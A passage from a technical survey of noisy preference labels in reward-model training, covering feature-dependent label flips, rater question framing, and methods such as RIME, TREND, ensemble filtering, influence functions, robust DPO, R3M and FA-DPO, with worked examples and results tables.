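Gao and colleagues compared three types of noise and found no significant difference between them at the same rate. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, reached a different conclusion with simulated robots. A program that knew the true reward labelled pairs of movements, and the researchers flipped 10–40% of the labels. They made the chance of a flip depend on features of the two movements instead of keeping it constant. In one version, flips were more likely the more alike the two movements looked. In another, the researchers flipped labels for pairs that the current reward model scored nearly equally. The robots learned with RIME, a filter that keeps labels close to the reward model's predictions and reverses some of those far from them.

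These are the average final scores for a two-legged running robot, where higher is better:

| Which labels flip | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Pairs that look alike | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Pairs with nearly equal predicted scores | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Pairs that combine both | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

Each number averages five runs, which often differed by 100 points or more, so only the large gaps, such as the collapse at 40%, deserve much weight. A filter like RIME can't easily detect flipped labels when the predicted scores are nearly equal, because a prediction close to 50% doesn't strongly favor either label. The flips are also all in the same region, so the reward model learns the wrong order there instead of a weaker version of the right one.

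The effect varied by robot. A walking robot performed better with flips on nearly equal scores than with random ones at noise rates of 10–30%. It also scored 360 with 40% flips on look-alike pairs, compared with 120 with random flips, probably because movements that look alike deserve similar rewards, so confusing them does little harm. Across all three robots, feature-dependent flips did more harm than random ones in 83% of comparisons at the 10% noise rate.

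Li and colleagues add that methods without any filter often beat RIME. RIME failed to be the best of four methods in 94% of cases on the running robot, 63% on the walker and 56% on a four-legged robot. If all four methods were equally good, each would fail 75% of the time, so RIME did badly on the runner but not on the other two.

They also let AI models that read images choose between movements. In a pole-balancing task, the smallest model was wrong on 45.8% of pairs, but the robot still learned fairly well from its labels. It scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was flipped at random. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images. Two larger models made far fewer mistakes, but the robot did worse with their labels than with equally frequent random flips, though each model had only a single run. An audit should therefore record how many labels were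 wrong and, for each wrong label, how much better the correct option was.

### Preventing errors at collection

Some noise comes from how the question is framed. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed on 69.00% and 66.53% of pairs, compared with 61.65% when a single question covered both. The formula implies error rates of 19%, 21% and 26%, respectively. A combined question leaves each rater to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety, and differences in those weightings look like noise. In quality inspections of 10% of the labels, approval was also lower for the combined question, at below 80% compared with at least 90% for the separate questions.

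Better-prepared raters may also help. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained, highly educated annotators with people hired from the general public on the same 209 items. The trained group matched an AI system's labels on 64% of items and the public group on 44%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three options. However, the AI's labels are not ground truth, and the groups differed in education as well as training.

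Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used random assignment to test several remedies for labels that mislead because raters judge by a different criterion than the algorithm assumes. Participants compared short clips of a vehicle that loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and gains 50 at its destination. Most algorithms assume that people prefer the clip that earns more points, a total called the partial return. People may instead prefer the clip with better decisions, measured by regret, which is the value lost compared with the best possible moves.

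The two can disagree. Suppose that in one clip the vehicle spends three moves collecting two coins on the way out of town, and in the other it spends three moves driving straight towards its destination. The coin clip earns −1 and the direct clip −3, but the detour leaves the vehicle six moves further away, so the direct route is better by 4 points overall. A rater who prefers the direct clip has made no mistake, but an algorithm that assumes partial return will treat the label as noise.

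Showing people each clip's partial return or regret moved their choices strongly towards that measure, and the algorithm learned good reward functions more often. This experiment, with about 40 people per group, was a proof of concept, because anyone who can display these measures already knows the true rewards and has no need to learn them. Teaching people to work out the measure themselves is practical, and it also shifted their choices in a smaller experiment with 10 people per group. The regret training improved the learned reward functions, but the partial-return training made them worse, even though people followed it well. When participants moved on to a new game, only the partial-return training still shifted their choices. Those with the regret training reported more trouble concentrating, so that training may have been too tiring.

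The easiest remedy was to reword the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people significantly towards partial return. The effect of "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was too small to distinguish from chance with nine people per group. The researchers designed another wording for a third measure, the change in expected final score, but in a version of the game with random teleports it significantly shifted choices towards regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured how closely people followed a chosen rule, not how often they were wrong, and they used simple grid games, so the wordings may not carry over to chat assistants or real robots. A developer can test this by giving a pilot group two or three versions of the question, along with items whose answers are known, before paying for the full dataset.

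## Finding and discarding wrong preference labels

If most labels are right, a reward model trained on them learns what people usually prefer, and it gives a low probability to any label that goes the other way. The simplest filter uses this probability to score each label:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{recorded label})$$

Here P comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. A label with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11, one with 0.5 scores 0.69, and one with 0.1 scores 2.30. The filter discards the labels with the highest scores. Training already computes this loss for every label, so the filter adds almost no computation.

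The score works best early in training. Suppose raters judge 100 similar comparisons and get 80 right. A model that can't yet tell the comparisons apart does best by giving the majority answer a probability of 0.80 every time, so the right labels score 0.22 and the wrong ones 1.61. Neural networks tend to learn shared patterns before exceptions. After more passes through the data, though, a large model can also fit the 20 wrong labels, perhaps by tying each one to an odd phrase in the answer. Once the model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.95, that label scores 0.05 and looks correct. Developers can avoid this by scoring labels during the first pass or two. They can also split the data into fifths and score each fifth with a model trained on the other four, so that no model scores a label it has trained on.

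Neither precaution helps where most of the labels are wrong. In the earlier example of hard items with a 60% flip rate, a true preference of 0.90 appeared as 0.42. A model that learns to predict 0.42 has a loss of 0.87 on right labels and 0.54 on wrong ones, so the filter discards the right ones first.

A high loss can also mean that a comparison is difficult. Zhang and colleagues tracked the loss of each pair in HH-RLHF over several training passes. Most pairs had a low, steady loss. Some had a high loss throughout, which suggests a wrong label or a difficult comparison. For others, the loss kept changing and the predictions were close to random. Many of these pairs contained responses that people also struggle to tell apart. A reward model trained only on steady, low-loss pairs produced a better language model than one trained on the full dataset, which had twice as many pairs.

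### RIME, step by step

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses this score to filter labels for simulated robots that learn from comparisons of short movement clips. A robot's movements change as it improves, so even a correct label can have a high loss if the clips differ from those the reward model was trained on. A fixed cut-off would discard many such labels.

RIME starts with a bound. Suppose the model's loss on the correct answer is at most ρ for every pair. The correct answer then has a probability of at least e^(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − e^(−ρ) for the wrong one. The loss of a wrong label must therefore be at least

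$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

(Cheng and colleagues state this as a Kullback-Leibler divergence between label and prediction, which equals the loss when the label is a definite choice.) If ρ is 0.2, correct labels have a loss of at most 0.2 and wrong labels have a loss of at least 1.71, so the two groups are easy to separate. But the two limits meet when ρ reaches 0.69, where P is 0.5. The bound therefore guarantees a separation only if the model already gives the correct answer a probability above 0.5 in every pair, which a model trained on noisy labels rarely does.

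Cheng and colleagues turn the bound into a moving threshold:

$$\tau = -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho + \beta s$$

Here ρ is the highest loss among the labels that the filter trusted at the last update, s is the standard deviation of the losses, α is 0.5, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training. With ρ = 0.5 and s = 0.4, for example, the threshold falls from 2.14 to 1.34. The filter initially keeps any label with a probability above 0.12, and this cutoff later rises to 0.26. The high initial threshold protects correct labels on unfamiliar movements but also lets more wrong labels through.

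RIME uses a separate, fixed threshold of 6.91 to choose which labels to reverse. It swaps the preferred clip only if the model gives the recorded label a probability below one in a thousand. RIME leaves labels between the two thresholds out of that update, but they can return later because it scores them again each time.

The filter would be useless at the start if the reward model had random weights. Robots trained this way first explore without labels, earning a reward for reaching unusual states. RIME trains the reward model to predict this exploration reward, so the model already has some information about the robot's movements when the labels arrive. Cheng and colleagues call this a warm start, and it also makes the robot less likely to lose the skills it learned while exploring once training switches to the learned reward.

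In RIME's tests, a program labeled comparisons using the true reward and flipped up to 30% of the labels. The baseline, PEBBLE, learns from the same kind of comparisons without a filter. Averaged over five error rates, RIME succeeded at pressing a button 86% of the time, compared with 50% for PEBBLE. The success rates were 52% and 19% on a sweeping task, and 42% and 26% on a hammering task. RIME showed no gain on a running robot, scoring 602 against PEBBLE's 605.

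The next table shows what each part contributed when 30% of the labels were wrong.

| Parts in use | Walking robot (score) | Button press (success) |
|---|---|---|
| None (PEBBLE) | 431 | 22% |
| Warm start | 483 | 26% |
| Warm start and reversing | 492 | 35% |
| Warm start and discarding | 693 | 51% |
| Discarding and reversing | 457 | 65% |
| All three | 741 | 80% |

Results varied widely between runs, so small differences mean little, but discarding labels clearly helped more than reversing them. A cruder filter dropped the labels with the highest loss, up to 30% of the total. It did almost as well on the button task, reaching 74%, but scored only 572 on the walking robot. The 30% limit matched the true error rate, which a developer would normally have to estimate.

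Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no robotics background to judge clips of a one-legged robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward written by experts, yet RIME learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 labels and clearly beat PEBBLE. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single task. Li and colleagues' tests, described earlier, show that RIME can fail badly when errors concentrate on pairs with nearly equal predicted scores.

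### Models that choose data for each other

A model that selects its own training data can reinforce its own mistakes. If it wrongly favours short answers, it discards labels that favour long ones, which could have corrected it. Training several models that each select data for another reduces this problem, because models with different starting weights make somewhat different mistakes.

*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models. In each batch, every model selects the 60% of labels with the lowest loss and passes them to the next model in a ring. The method also needs a rough estimate of the noise rate and, in its full form, one to three expert demonstrations of the task.

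With 40% of labels flipped, PEBBLE never learned to press the button. The three models succeeded about 40% of the time without demonstrations and about 90% with one, so the filter accounts for only part of the headline result. RIME and PEBBLE still did worse than TREND when given the same demonstrations. On a hammer task with the same noise rate, models that chose their own data beat PEBBLE but did worse than the ring.

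Huang and colleagues also report that about 80% of the selected labels were correct on the hammer task at 40% noise. At that noise level, 60 of every 100 labels are correct. The filter keeps 60 labels, of which about 48 are correct. It therefore removes about 28 of the 40 wrong labels, but also about 12 of the 60 correct ones.

These errors came from randomly flipping labels. In another test, an AI model called Gemini 1.5 Flash compared images of a robot opening a drawer and got 36.4% of the labels wrong. TREND still succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with about 40% for a method that used the same labels and one demonstration but no filter. On two other tasks, where up to half of Gemini's labels were wrong, both methods performed poorly.

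Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to text with two reward models, which they call collaborative reward modelling. Each model selects the pairs in which it most strongly favours the recorded winner, and the other model trains on them. Each model selects a share of pairs equal to one minus the estimated noise rate. Training also moves from easy pairs to hard ones, which stops one model from falling far behind the other.

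With 40% of labels flipped, filtering raised RewardBench accuracy to 74.4% for HH-RLHF, 72.1% for UltraFeedback and 69.4% for Skywork-Reward, gains of 10, 6 and 9 points over the unfiltered reward models in the earlier table. On HH-RLHF's own test labels, accuracy rose only about one point, from 60.0% to 61.1%, though those labels also contain errors, which may hide some of the improvement. Removing random errors can't fully explain the RewardBench gain on HH-RLHF, because the gain was larger, at 11 points, without added flips.

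The filter discards pairs with a small predicted difference first, whether or not their labels are right. Two models trained on labels from the same raters will also treat any bias they share as good data when they select examples for each other.

### Ensembles, committees and model judges

Another way to score a label is to average several models' estimates of how much better the chosen answer is. For K reward models, this preference strength is

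$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(\text{chosen}) - r_k(\text{rejected})\big)$$

A strongly negative gap suggests that the label is flipped, a gap near zero suggests a close call, and a strongly positive gap suggests a clear preference. With a single model, ranking labels by gap gives the same order as ranking them by loss, because the Bradley-Terry formula converts one into the other. The benefit comes from averaging the gap across models, which reduces the random variation from any one training run.

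*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to keep labels with large, consistent preference differences. On such data, the loss measured on a sample is closer to the loss expected over all data. The paper also reports better reward models on three open-source language models. However, the filter also removes correct labels on close calls, including hard examples that the reward model may need.

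Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets without adding any noise. One method, from Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), used an ensemble of eight reward models trained on the dataset itself. Another used a committee of six public reward models and flagged a label if more than half preferred the rejected answer. A third had GPT-4o score both answers and flagged the label if the rejected one scored higher. Yeh and Li discarded or reversed the flagged labels, trained a language model with DPO, and had a separate reward model score its answers.

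| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Ensemble, discard | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Ensemble, reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Committee, discard | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o, discard | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

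Discarding the labels that the committee flagged gave the best score on every dataset, but there is reason for caution. Yeh and Li also tried a stricter rule that discarded a label only if all six models rejected it. This should remove fewer labels and change the result less, but the score on PKU-SafeRLHF fell to 3.27, about half the score without cleaning. The drop suggests that single training runs can vary widely.

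The committee may also be less independent than it looks. Yeh and Li chose its members from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the top 20 models there shared a base model or very similar training data. If the reward model that scored the final answers favors similar answers, the committee's advantage partly reflects agreement with that model.

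A model judge is easy to use because it needs only a prompt, but it makes particular kinds of mistake. Yeh and Li examined 50 HH-RLHF pairs that only GPT-4o flagged and 50 that only the committee flagged. Most of these pairs had answers of similar quality. When both answers were harmful, GPT-4o still had to choose one, so it kept the pair about half the time, while the committee was more likely to be divided and remove the pair.

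Filtering with a judge also discards a lot of data. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), a judge's labels matched 68.12% of the human labels on answers from Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. Removing every pair where the two disagreed would discard about 49,000 of the 155,000 pairs, probably including many with correct human labels.

### Influence functions

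The methods so far ask whether a label fits the rest of the data or another model's predictions. Influence functions estimate whether removing a label would improve the reward model's performance on a clean set. For n training labels, removing label z changes the clean-set loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{clean}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L_{\text{clean}}^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z)$$

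The gradient ∇ℓ(z) gives the direction in which moving the model's weights would increase the loss on z. The gradient of the clean-set loss does the same for the clean set, and H describes how sharply the training loss curves around the current weights. If the result is negative, removing the label should help.

An influence score can lead to the opposite decision from a loss-based filter. Suppose raters favour long answers regardless of content, and the reward model has a single weight, on length. The model gives the longer of two answers a 0.6 chance of winning, but a lower weight would reduce the loss on the clean set. A label for the longer answer has a loss of 0.51 and one for the shorter answer has a loss of 0.92, so a loss-based filter discards the label for the shorter answer first. Let n be 1,000, H be 0.5 and the slope of the clean-set loss be 0.2. Removing the label for the longer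 answer lowers the clean-set loss by 0.00016, so the influence score marks that label as harmful. Removing the label for the shorter answer raises the clean-set loss by 0.00024.

This makes influence functions useful against a bias that most raters share, provided the clean set doesn't share it. But in this example every label for a longer answer looks harmful, including those where the longer answer was better. A small clean set can also cause the filter to make errors by chance, and it is of little help on topics it doesn't cover. Influence is also hard to compute. For a reward model with 8 billion weights, H has 64 billion billion entries, so developers have to approximate it.

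### Curation at scale

Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million, or 65%. All the pairs with original human labels went into the first stage, which collected about a million pairs in total. The tens of millions left for the second stage had been labelled automatically, so the 35% discarded is not an error rate for human labels.

Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, worked on the first stage for about nine months and produced roughly 100,000 labels, at 2,000–3,000 a week. They had to check facts with a search engine and have code run before judging it. They could consult AI models but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts. After each of eight rounds, the team tested a reward model against the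 human labels and looked for new pairs similar to those the model got wrong.

The second stage was automated. It kept a pair if the best reward model from the first stage gave the recorded label a probability above 0.5. Otherwise, language models re-evaluated the pair. The team also trained a "gold" reward model only on human-verified labels. Another check kept a pair if its label agreed with this gold model and with either the language models or the best reward model.

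The most useful comparison removes human guidance from the filter. These are average benchmark scores after the eight rounds of the first stage:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models without human guidance | 74.2 |
| The same, plus reversed labels | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| The same, plus reversed labels | 83.0 |

Human guidance accounted for most of the gain, but a quick second look by a person helped little. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they had notes on what a good answer should contain, and 3.2 points when they used the full procedure and its tools. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model. About 290,000 curated pairs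 were enough for an 8-billion-weight model to beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion weights.

### Discard or reverse?

Liu and colleagues gained four points by reversing labels, whereas Yeh and Li usually got worse results from reversing labels than from discarding them. How often the flagged labels are wrong could explain much of the difference, because reversing a correct label adds an error to the data, while discarding it only removes a useful example.

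Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a filter flags 200. If the errors are random, the earlier formula applies: n labels with a noise rate of ε carry about as much information as n(1 − 2ε)² correct ones. The original 1,000 labels are then equivalent to about 360 correct ones.

| Share of flagged labels that are wrong | After discarding | After reversing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 800 labels, 10% wrong, worth 512 | 1,000 labels, 16% wrong, worth 462 |
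| 70% | 800 labels, 7.5% wrong, worth 578 | 1,000 labels, 12% wrong, worth 578 |
| 92% | 800 labels, 2% wrong, worth 737 | 1,000 labels, 3.2% wrong, worth 876 |

In this example, reversing is better only if more than 70% of the flagged labels are wrong. Liu and colleagues asked people to check samples of the reversed labels. With two ordinary reward models as the filter, people agreed with 60% of the reversals. With the human-guided pair of models, they agreed with 92%. (For the labels that the filters kept, agreement was 71% and 86%.)

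Reversing a label also assumes that one of the answers is good enough to prefer. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that their committee had flagged and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. The answers were generic or made up, so reversing the labels couldn't turn these pairs into useful examples.

### Setting the threshold

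Many filters remove a fixed share of the data, ideally equal to the noise rate found in an audit. TREND did worse when it kept too many labels or too few, while Zhang and colleagues got competitive results when they kept anywhere from 70% to 90%. Removing a fixed share does harm if the estimated noise rate is far off. For example, if only 10% of the labels are wrong and a filter keeps 60%, it discards at least 30 correct labels in every 100.

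Yeh and Li recommend removing 20–30%, but their scores for the ensemble method show no clear optimum. On HH-RLHF, removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% gave scores of 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06, compared with 6.00 for no cleaning. On UltraFeedback, every level of removal lowered the score, and removing more lowered it further. Their main comparison also uses the best of the four levels for each dataset, which biases the comparison in the method's favor.

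With a threshold on the model's confidence, the share of data kept can vary with the dataset. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a two-sided threshold to choose data for part of its training. With a threshold of 0.9, it accepts the model's answer if the probability is at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, and leaves out everything in between. Because this method ignores the recorded labels, the labels it produces are only as accurate as the model. RIME is more cautious, keeping most recorded labels and changing one only in extreme cases.

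A developer with a clean set can choose both thresholds by counting the wrong and right labels above each candidate. Suppose the scoring model has not trained on any of the earlier clean set, in which 80 of the 400 recorded labels are wrong. A loss threshold of 1.2 flags 60 wrong labels and 40 right ones, while a threshold of 3 flags 30 wrong and 3 right. Reversing the labels above 3 makes sense because 91% of them are wrong. The 30 wrong and 37 right labels between 1.2 and 3 are better discarded, since neither the recorded label nor its opposite is reliable. This leaves 333 labels with 23 errors, which cuts the noise rate from 20% to about 7%. The 91% is based on only 33 labels and could be off by about ten points, so the developer should check more labels above 3 before reversing thousands of them.

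## Correcting or down-weighting labels instead of discarding them

The filters described so far give each label a weight of 1, 0 or −1, depending on whether they keep, discard or reverse it. Training can also use weights in between. For comparisons that are nearly tied, the best weight for a label with a probability q of being wrong is proportional to 1 − 2q. The value of 1 − 2q is 0.8 for a label with a 10% chance of being wrong, 0 at 50%, and −0.8 at 90%, where the reversed label is probably right.

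### When a doubtful label is worth keeping

Suppose 5% of 800 unflagged labels are wrong, as are 20% of another 200 that a filter has flagged. By the earlier measure, the unflagged labels carry as much information as 648 correct ones. Adding the flagged labels at full weight raises this to 706, and adding them at the best weight raises it to 720, an 11% gain over discarding them. That gain matters much more to a team that can afford only 1,000 labels than to one with a million. If 35% of the flagged labels are wrong, adding them at full weight lowers the total from 648 to 608, and even the best weight raises it only to 666.

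Down-weighting also suits uncertain scores. With the earlier loss threshold of 1.2, a filter keeps a label with a probability of 0.304 and discards one with 0.298, although a second training run could easily reverse their order. If the weight changes gradually with the score, such small differences hardly affect how much each label counts.

Deleting labels can skew the sample too. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels concern medical questions, where the answers are hard to compare. A filter that removes 60% of these and 10% of the rest cuts the medical share from 10% to 4.7%, so the reward model has less training data on the questions where it is already weakest.

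In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) sorted HH-RLHF validation pairs by preference strength, averaged over ten reward models, and compared the recorded labels with GPT-4's choices in groups of 500. The labels matched GPT-4's choices 96% of the time in the top group, 54% in the group with strengths closest to zero and 16% in the bottom group. GPT-4 also makes mistakes, but if it is roughly right, the bottom labels are useful once reversed, while those near zero carry almost no information about which answer is better.

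Label smoothing is a simple way to act on such scores. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the recorded winner towards 1, whereas label smoothing aims for a lower target t:

$$\text{loss} = -t\,\ln P - (1-t)\,\ln(1-P)$$

Wang and colleagues set a separate training target for each label by putting its preference strength into the Bradley-Terry formula. A target of 0 reverses the label completely. In one pair, the annotator had preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of advice on studying for a test. The strength was −5.86, which gives a target of 0.003, so training treats the label as reversed. In another pair, the two answers were nearly identical questions. The strength was 0.0027, which gives a target of 0.50, so the reward model learns to score the two answers equally. It could not learn this if a filter had deleted the pair.

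### Correcting for a known flip rate

If labels are flipped at random and the developer knows how often, a change to the loss can cancel the flips' average effect. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applies this idea to DPO, which treats an answer's reward as the logarithm of the ratio between its current probability and its probability before training.

Let ℓ₊ be the ordinary loss on a label as recorded, and ℓ₋ the loss on the same label reversed. The goal is a pair of corrected losses, L₊ and L₋, that average out to the ordinary loss on the true label when a share ε of labels are flips:

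$$(1-\varepsilon)L_+ + \varepsilon L_- = \ell_+, \qquad (1-\varepsilon)L_- + \varepsilon L_+ = \ell_-$$

Multiplying the left equation by 1 − ε and the right one by ε, then subtracting, removes L₋. What remains on the left is (1 − ε)² − ε², or 1 − 2ε, times L₊, so

$$L_+ = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_+ - \varepsilon\,\ell_-}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Dividing by 1 − 2ε causes trouble because this term approaches zero as the flip rate approaches 50%. Suppose the model gives the better answer a probability of 0.90, so the ordinary loss is 0.11. The corrected losses in each row below still average 0.11, but the numbers that cancel to produce that average get larger as the flip rate rises. The last column gives the number of labels needed to bring the typical error in that average down to 0.1.

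| Flip rate | Loss on a correct label | Loss on a flipped label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.17 | 2.58 | 70 |
| 20% | −0.63 | 3.03 | 210 |
| 30% | −1.54 | 3.95 | 630 |
| 40% | −4.29 | 6.70 | 2,900 |
| 45% | −9.78 | 12.19 | 12,000 |
| 49% | −53.73 | 56.13 | 300,000 |

A small mistake about the flip rate causes a similar problem. Given an observed preference rate, the corrected loss leads the model to learn

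$$P = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - \varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With a true preference of 0.90 and 40% flips, the observed rate is 0.58, and the formula recovers 0.90. If the developer assumes 38% flips instead, the model learns 0.83. At an assumed 42%, it learns 1.00, which requires an infinite reward gap, and above 42% the loss has no minimum. When the true flip rate is 20%, the same two-point errors only move the result to 0.88 or 0.93. The earlier clean set of 400 labels estimated the noise rate to within four points, which is accurate enough at 20% but not at 40%.

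Label smoothing is more stable but doesn't undo the flips. In the earlier example, 20% flips lowered a true preference of 0.90 to an observed 0.74. With a smoothing target of 0.80, the model learns 0.64, so the reward gap shrinks from 1.05 to 0.59 instead of returning to its true value of 2.20. The better answer still scores higher, and the model is less likely to become overconfident about wrong labels.

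Chowdhury and colleagues also prove a limit on the error of the trained model, assuming a simple class of models and training data with good coverage. For n labels and d adjustable weights, the limit is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The first factor is 1.7 when 20% of labels are flipped, 5 at 40% and 50 at 49%. In the reported experiments on film-review sentiment and HH-RLHF with added flips, robust DPO performed better than ordinary DPO or label smoothing. The proof assumes the flip rate is known, but in practice it is tuned by cross-validation.

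### R3M: an error term for each label

R3M, which Bukharin and colleagues published in 2024, doesn't need a flip rate. It adds an error term δ to the reward gap D of each label, so that the model can explain a surprising label as a mistake instead of changing its rewards to fit. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the curve from the Bradley-Terry formula, training minimises

$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\sigma(D_i+\delta_i) + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\delta_i|$$

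Without the penalty λ, the model could explain every label as an error. For a positive error term, the slope of F is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \delta_i} = \lambda - \frac{1-\sigma(D_i+\delta_i)}{n}$$

If the slope is positive when δ is zero, increasing δ would raise the penalty by more than it lowers the loss, so δ stays at zero. This holds for most labels, because an absolute-value penalty has the same slope λ however small δ is. A squared penalty has zero slope at δ = 0, so nearly every label would get a small error term. If the slope is negative, δ grows until the slope reaches zero, where (1 − σ(D + δ))/n equals λ.

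That fraction is also the label's pull, meaning how strongly it pushes the reward gap during training, because F depends on D and δ only through their sum in the logarithm. The pull is therefore

$$\min\left(\frac{1-\sigma(D_i)}{n},\ \lambda\right)$$

Suppose λ is 0.5/n. A label with a probability of 0.7 keeps its ordinary pull of 0.3/n. One with a probability of 0.1 gets an error term of 2.20, which reduces its pull from 0.9/n to 0.5/n. Unlike a discarded label, it still has some influence, so the model can learn from it if it is correct and similar labels agree. For the same reason, many wrong labels that share a bias can still mislead the model.

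Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the learned rewards is at most a constant times (s + m)/n, where s is the number of corrupted labels, m is the number of prompts times the number of possible answers, and n is the total number of labels. If s is no larger than m, this bound matches the one for clean data up to a constant factor. With 100 prompts and 10 answers each, m is 1,000, so the match holds for up to about 1,000 corrupted labels, which is 10% of 10,000 labels but only 0.1% of a million. The bound shrinks to zero only if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset, which rules out a constant noise rate such as 20%.

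The theorem sets λ to 1/n. No label's influence can reach 1/n, so every error term is zero and the method is the same as ordinary training. The theorem therefore shows that a few corrupted labels do limited damage, but not that R3M reduces that damage. The case for R3M rests on experiments with smaller values of λ.

In the control experiments, three simulated robots learned from labels with three kinds of error. Some labels were more random when the true rewards were close, some came from a short-sighted judge who gave more weight to the end of a clip, and some were wrong on the clearest pairs. R3M beat ordinary training in 26 of 27 combinations of robot, error type and severity. At one level of random error, it raised a hopping robot's score from 0.41 to 0.65, where 1 is the score of a robot trained on the true reward. The runs varied widely, however, and scores stayed low in the hardest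 case, where a quarter of the labels were wrong, all on the clearest pairs. There, R3M raised the three robots' scores from 0.09, 0.21 and 0.08 to 0.21, 0.26 and 0.16.

For text, Bukharin and colleagues combined R3M with DPO and trained Llama-2 7B on human labels with no added errors. Claude 3 Sonnet then compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model. One baseline was to discard labels with a small or negative learned reward gap and then retrain.

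| Method | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| DPO after discarding | 55.1% | 62.6% |
| DPO with R3M | 64.1% | 62.1% |

Each win rate comes from 800 prompts and could be off by about three points, so R3M and discarding are effectively tied on summaries. On dialogue, discarding did worse than no filter, and R3M clearly beat discarding with half the computation. R3M gave an error term to only 1.2% of the dialogue labels, which come from HH-RLHF, while Cleanlab flagged 39% of the same dataset. Both percentages depend heavily on the method's settings, and neither replaces an audit.

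### Estimating each label's chance of being wrong

A single flip rate is too crude if some comparisons are harder than others, but an item's label alone is not enough to determine its flip rate. If 60% of raters choose an answer, the true preference may be 60% with no labels flipped, or 90% with 37.5% of labels flipped. Telling these cases apart requires extra information, such as text features, the annotator's identity or a set of clean labels.

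FA-DPO, which Xu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, uses features of the text. Its estimator, a logistic regression on the features described earlier, predicts a flip rate ε for each pair. The language model then trains on the probability of the recorded label after possible flipping:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln\big((1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P)\big)$$

Differentiating this loss with respect to the reward gap gives a pull of

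$$(1-P)\cdot\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)P}{(1-2\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon}$$

The pull is zero at a flip rate of 50% and reverses above that. The next table compares the methods at a flip rate of 20%, leaving out the factor 1/n and capping R3M at 0.5. P is the probability the model currently assigns to the recorded label.

| Method | P = 0.9 | P = 0.5 | P = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
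| Label smoothing | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Robust DPO | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1.23 |
| R3M | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| FA-DPO | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Robust DPO adds 0.33 to the weight of every label, including labels that are almost certainly wrong, and relies on the correct labels to outweigh them. FA-DPO instead reduces the weight of labels to which the model assigns very low probability. This works well once the model is mostly right, but early in training it could down-weight the labels that would correct the model. Xu and colleagues therefore train the flip estimator first, then alternate between updating it and updating the language model. In one setting with 20% flips, training the estimator first raised accuracy from 77.0% to 98.4%.

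The theory behind FA-DPO shows that it has the same best solution as training on clean labels if the estimated flip rates are right, and that the flip-rate estimator converges quickly if the language model's preferences are already accurate. Neither condition holds at the start of training, so the proofs don't guarantee that the estimator and the language model will correct each other.

To test FA-DPO, Xu and colleagues added flips that followed a rule based on features of the answers. They gave the estimator only the length features, so that it couldn't match the rule exactly. These are the accuracies of a small language model, Pythia-1B, on unaltered UltraFeedback labels:

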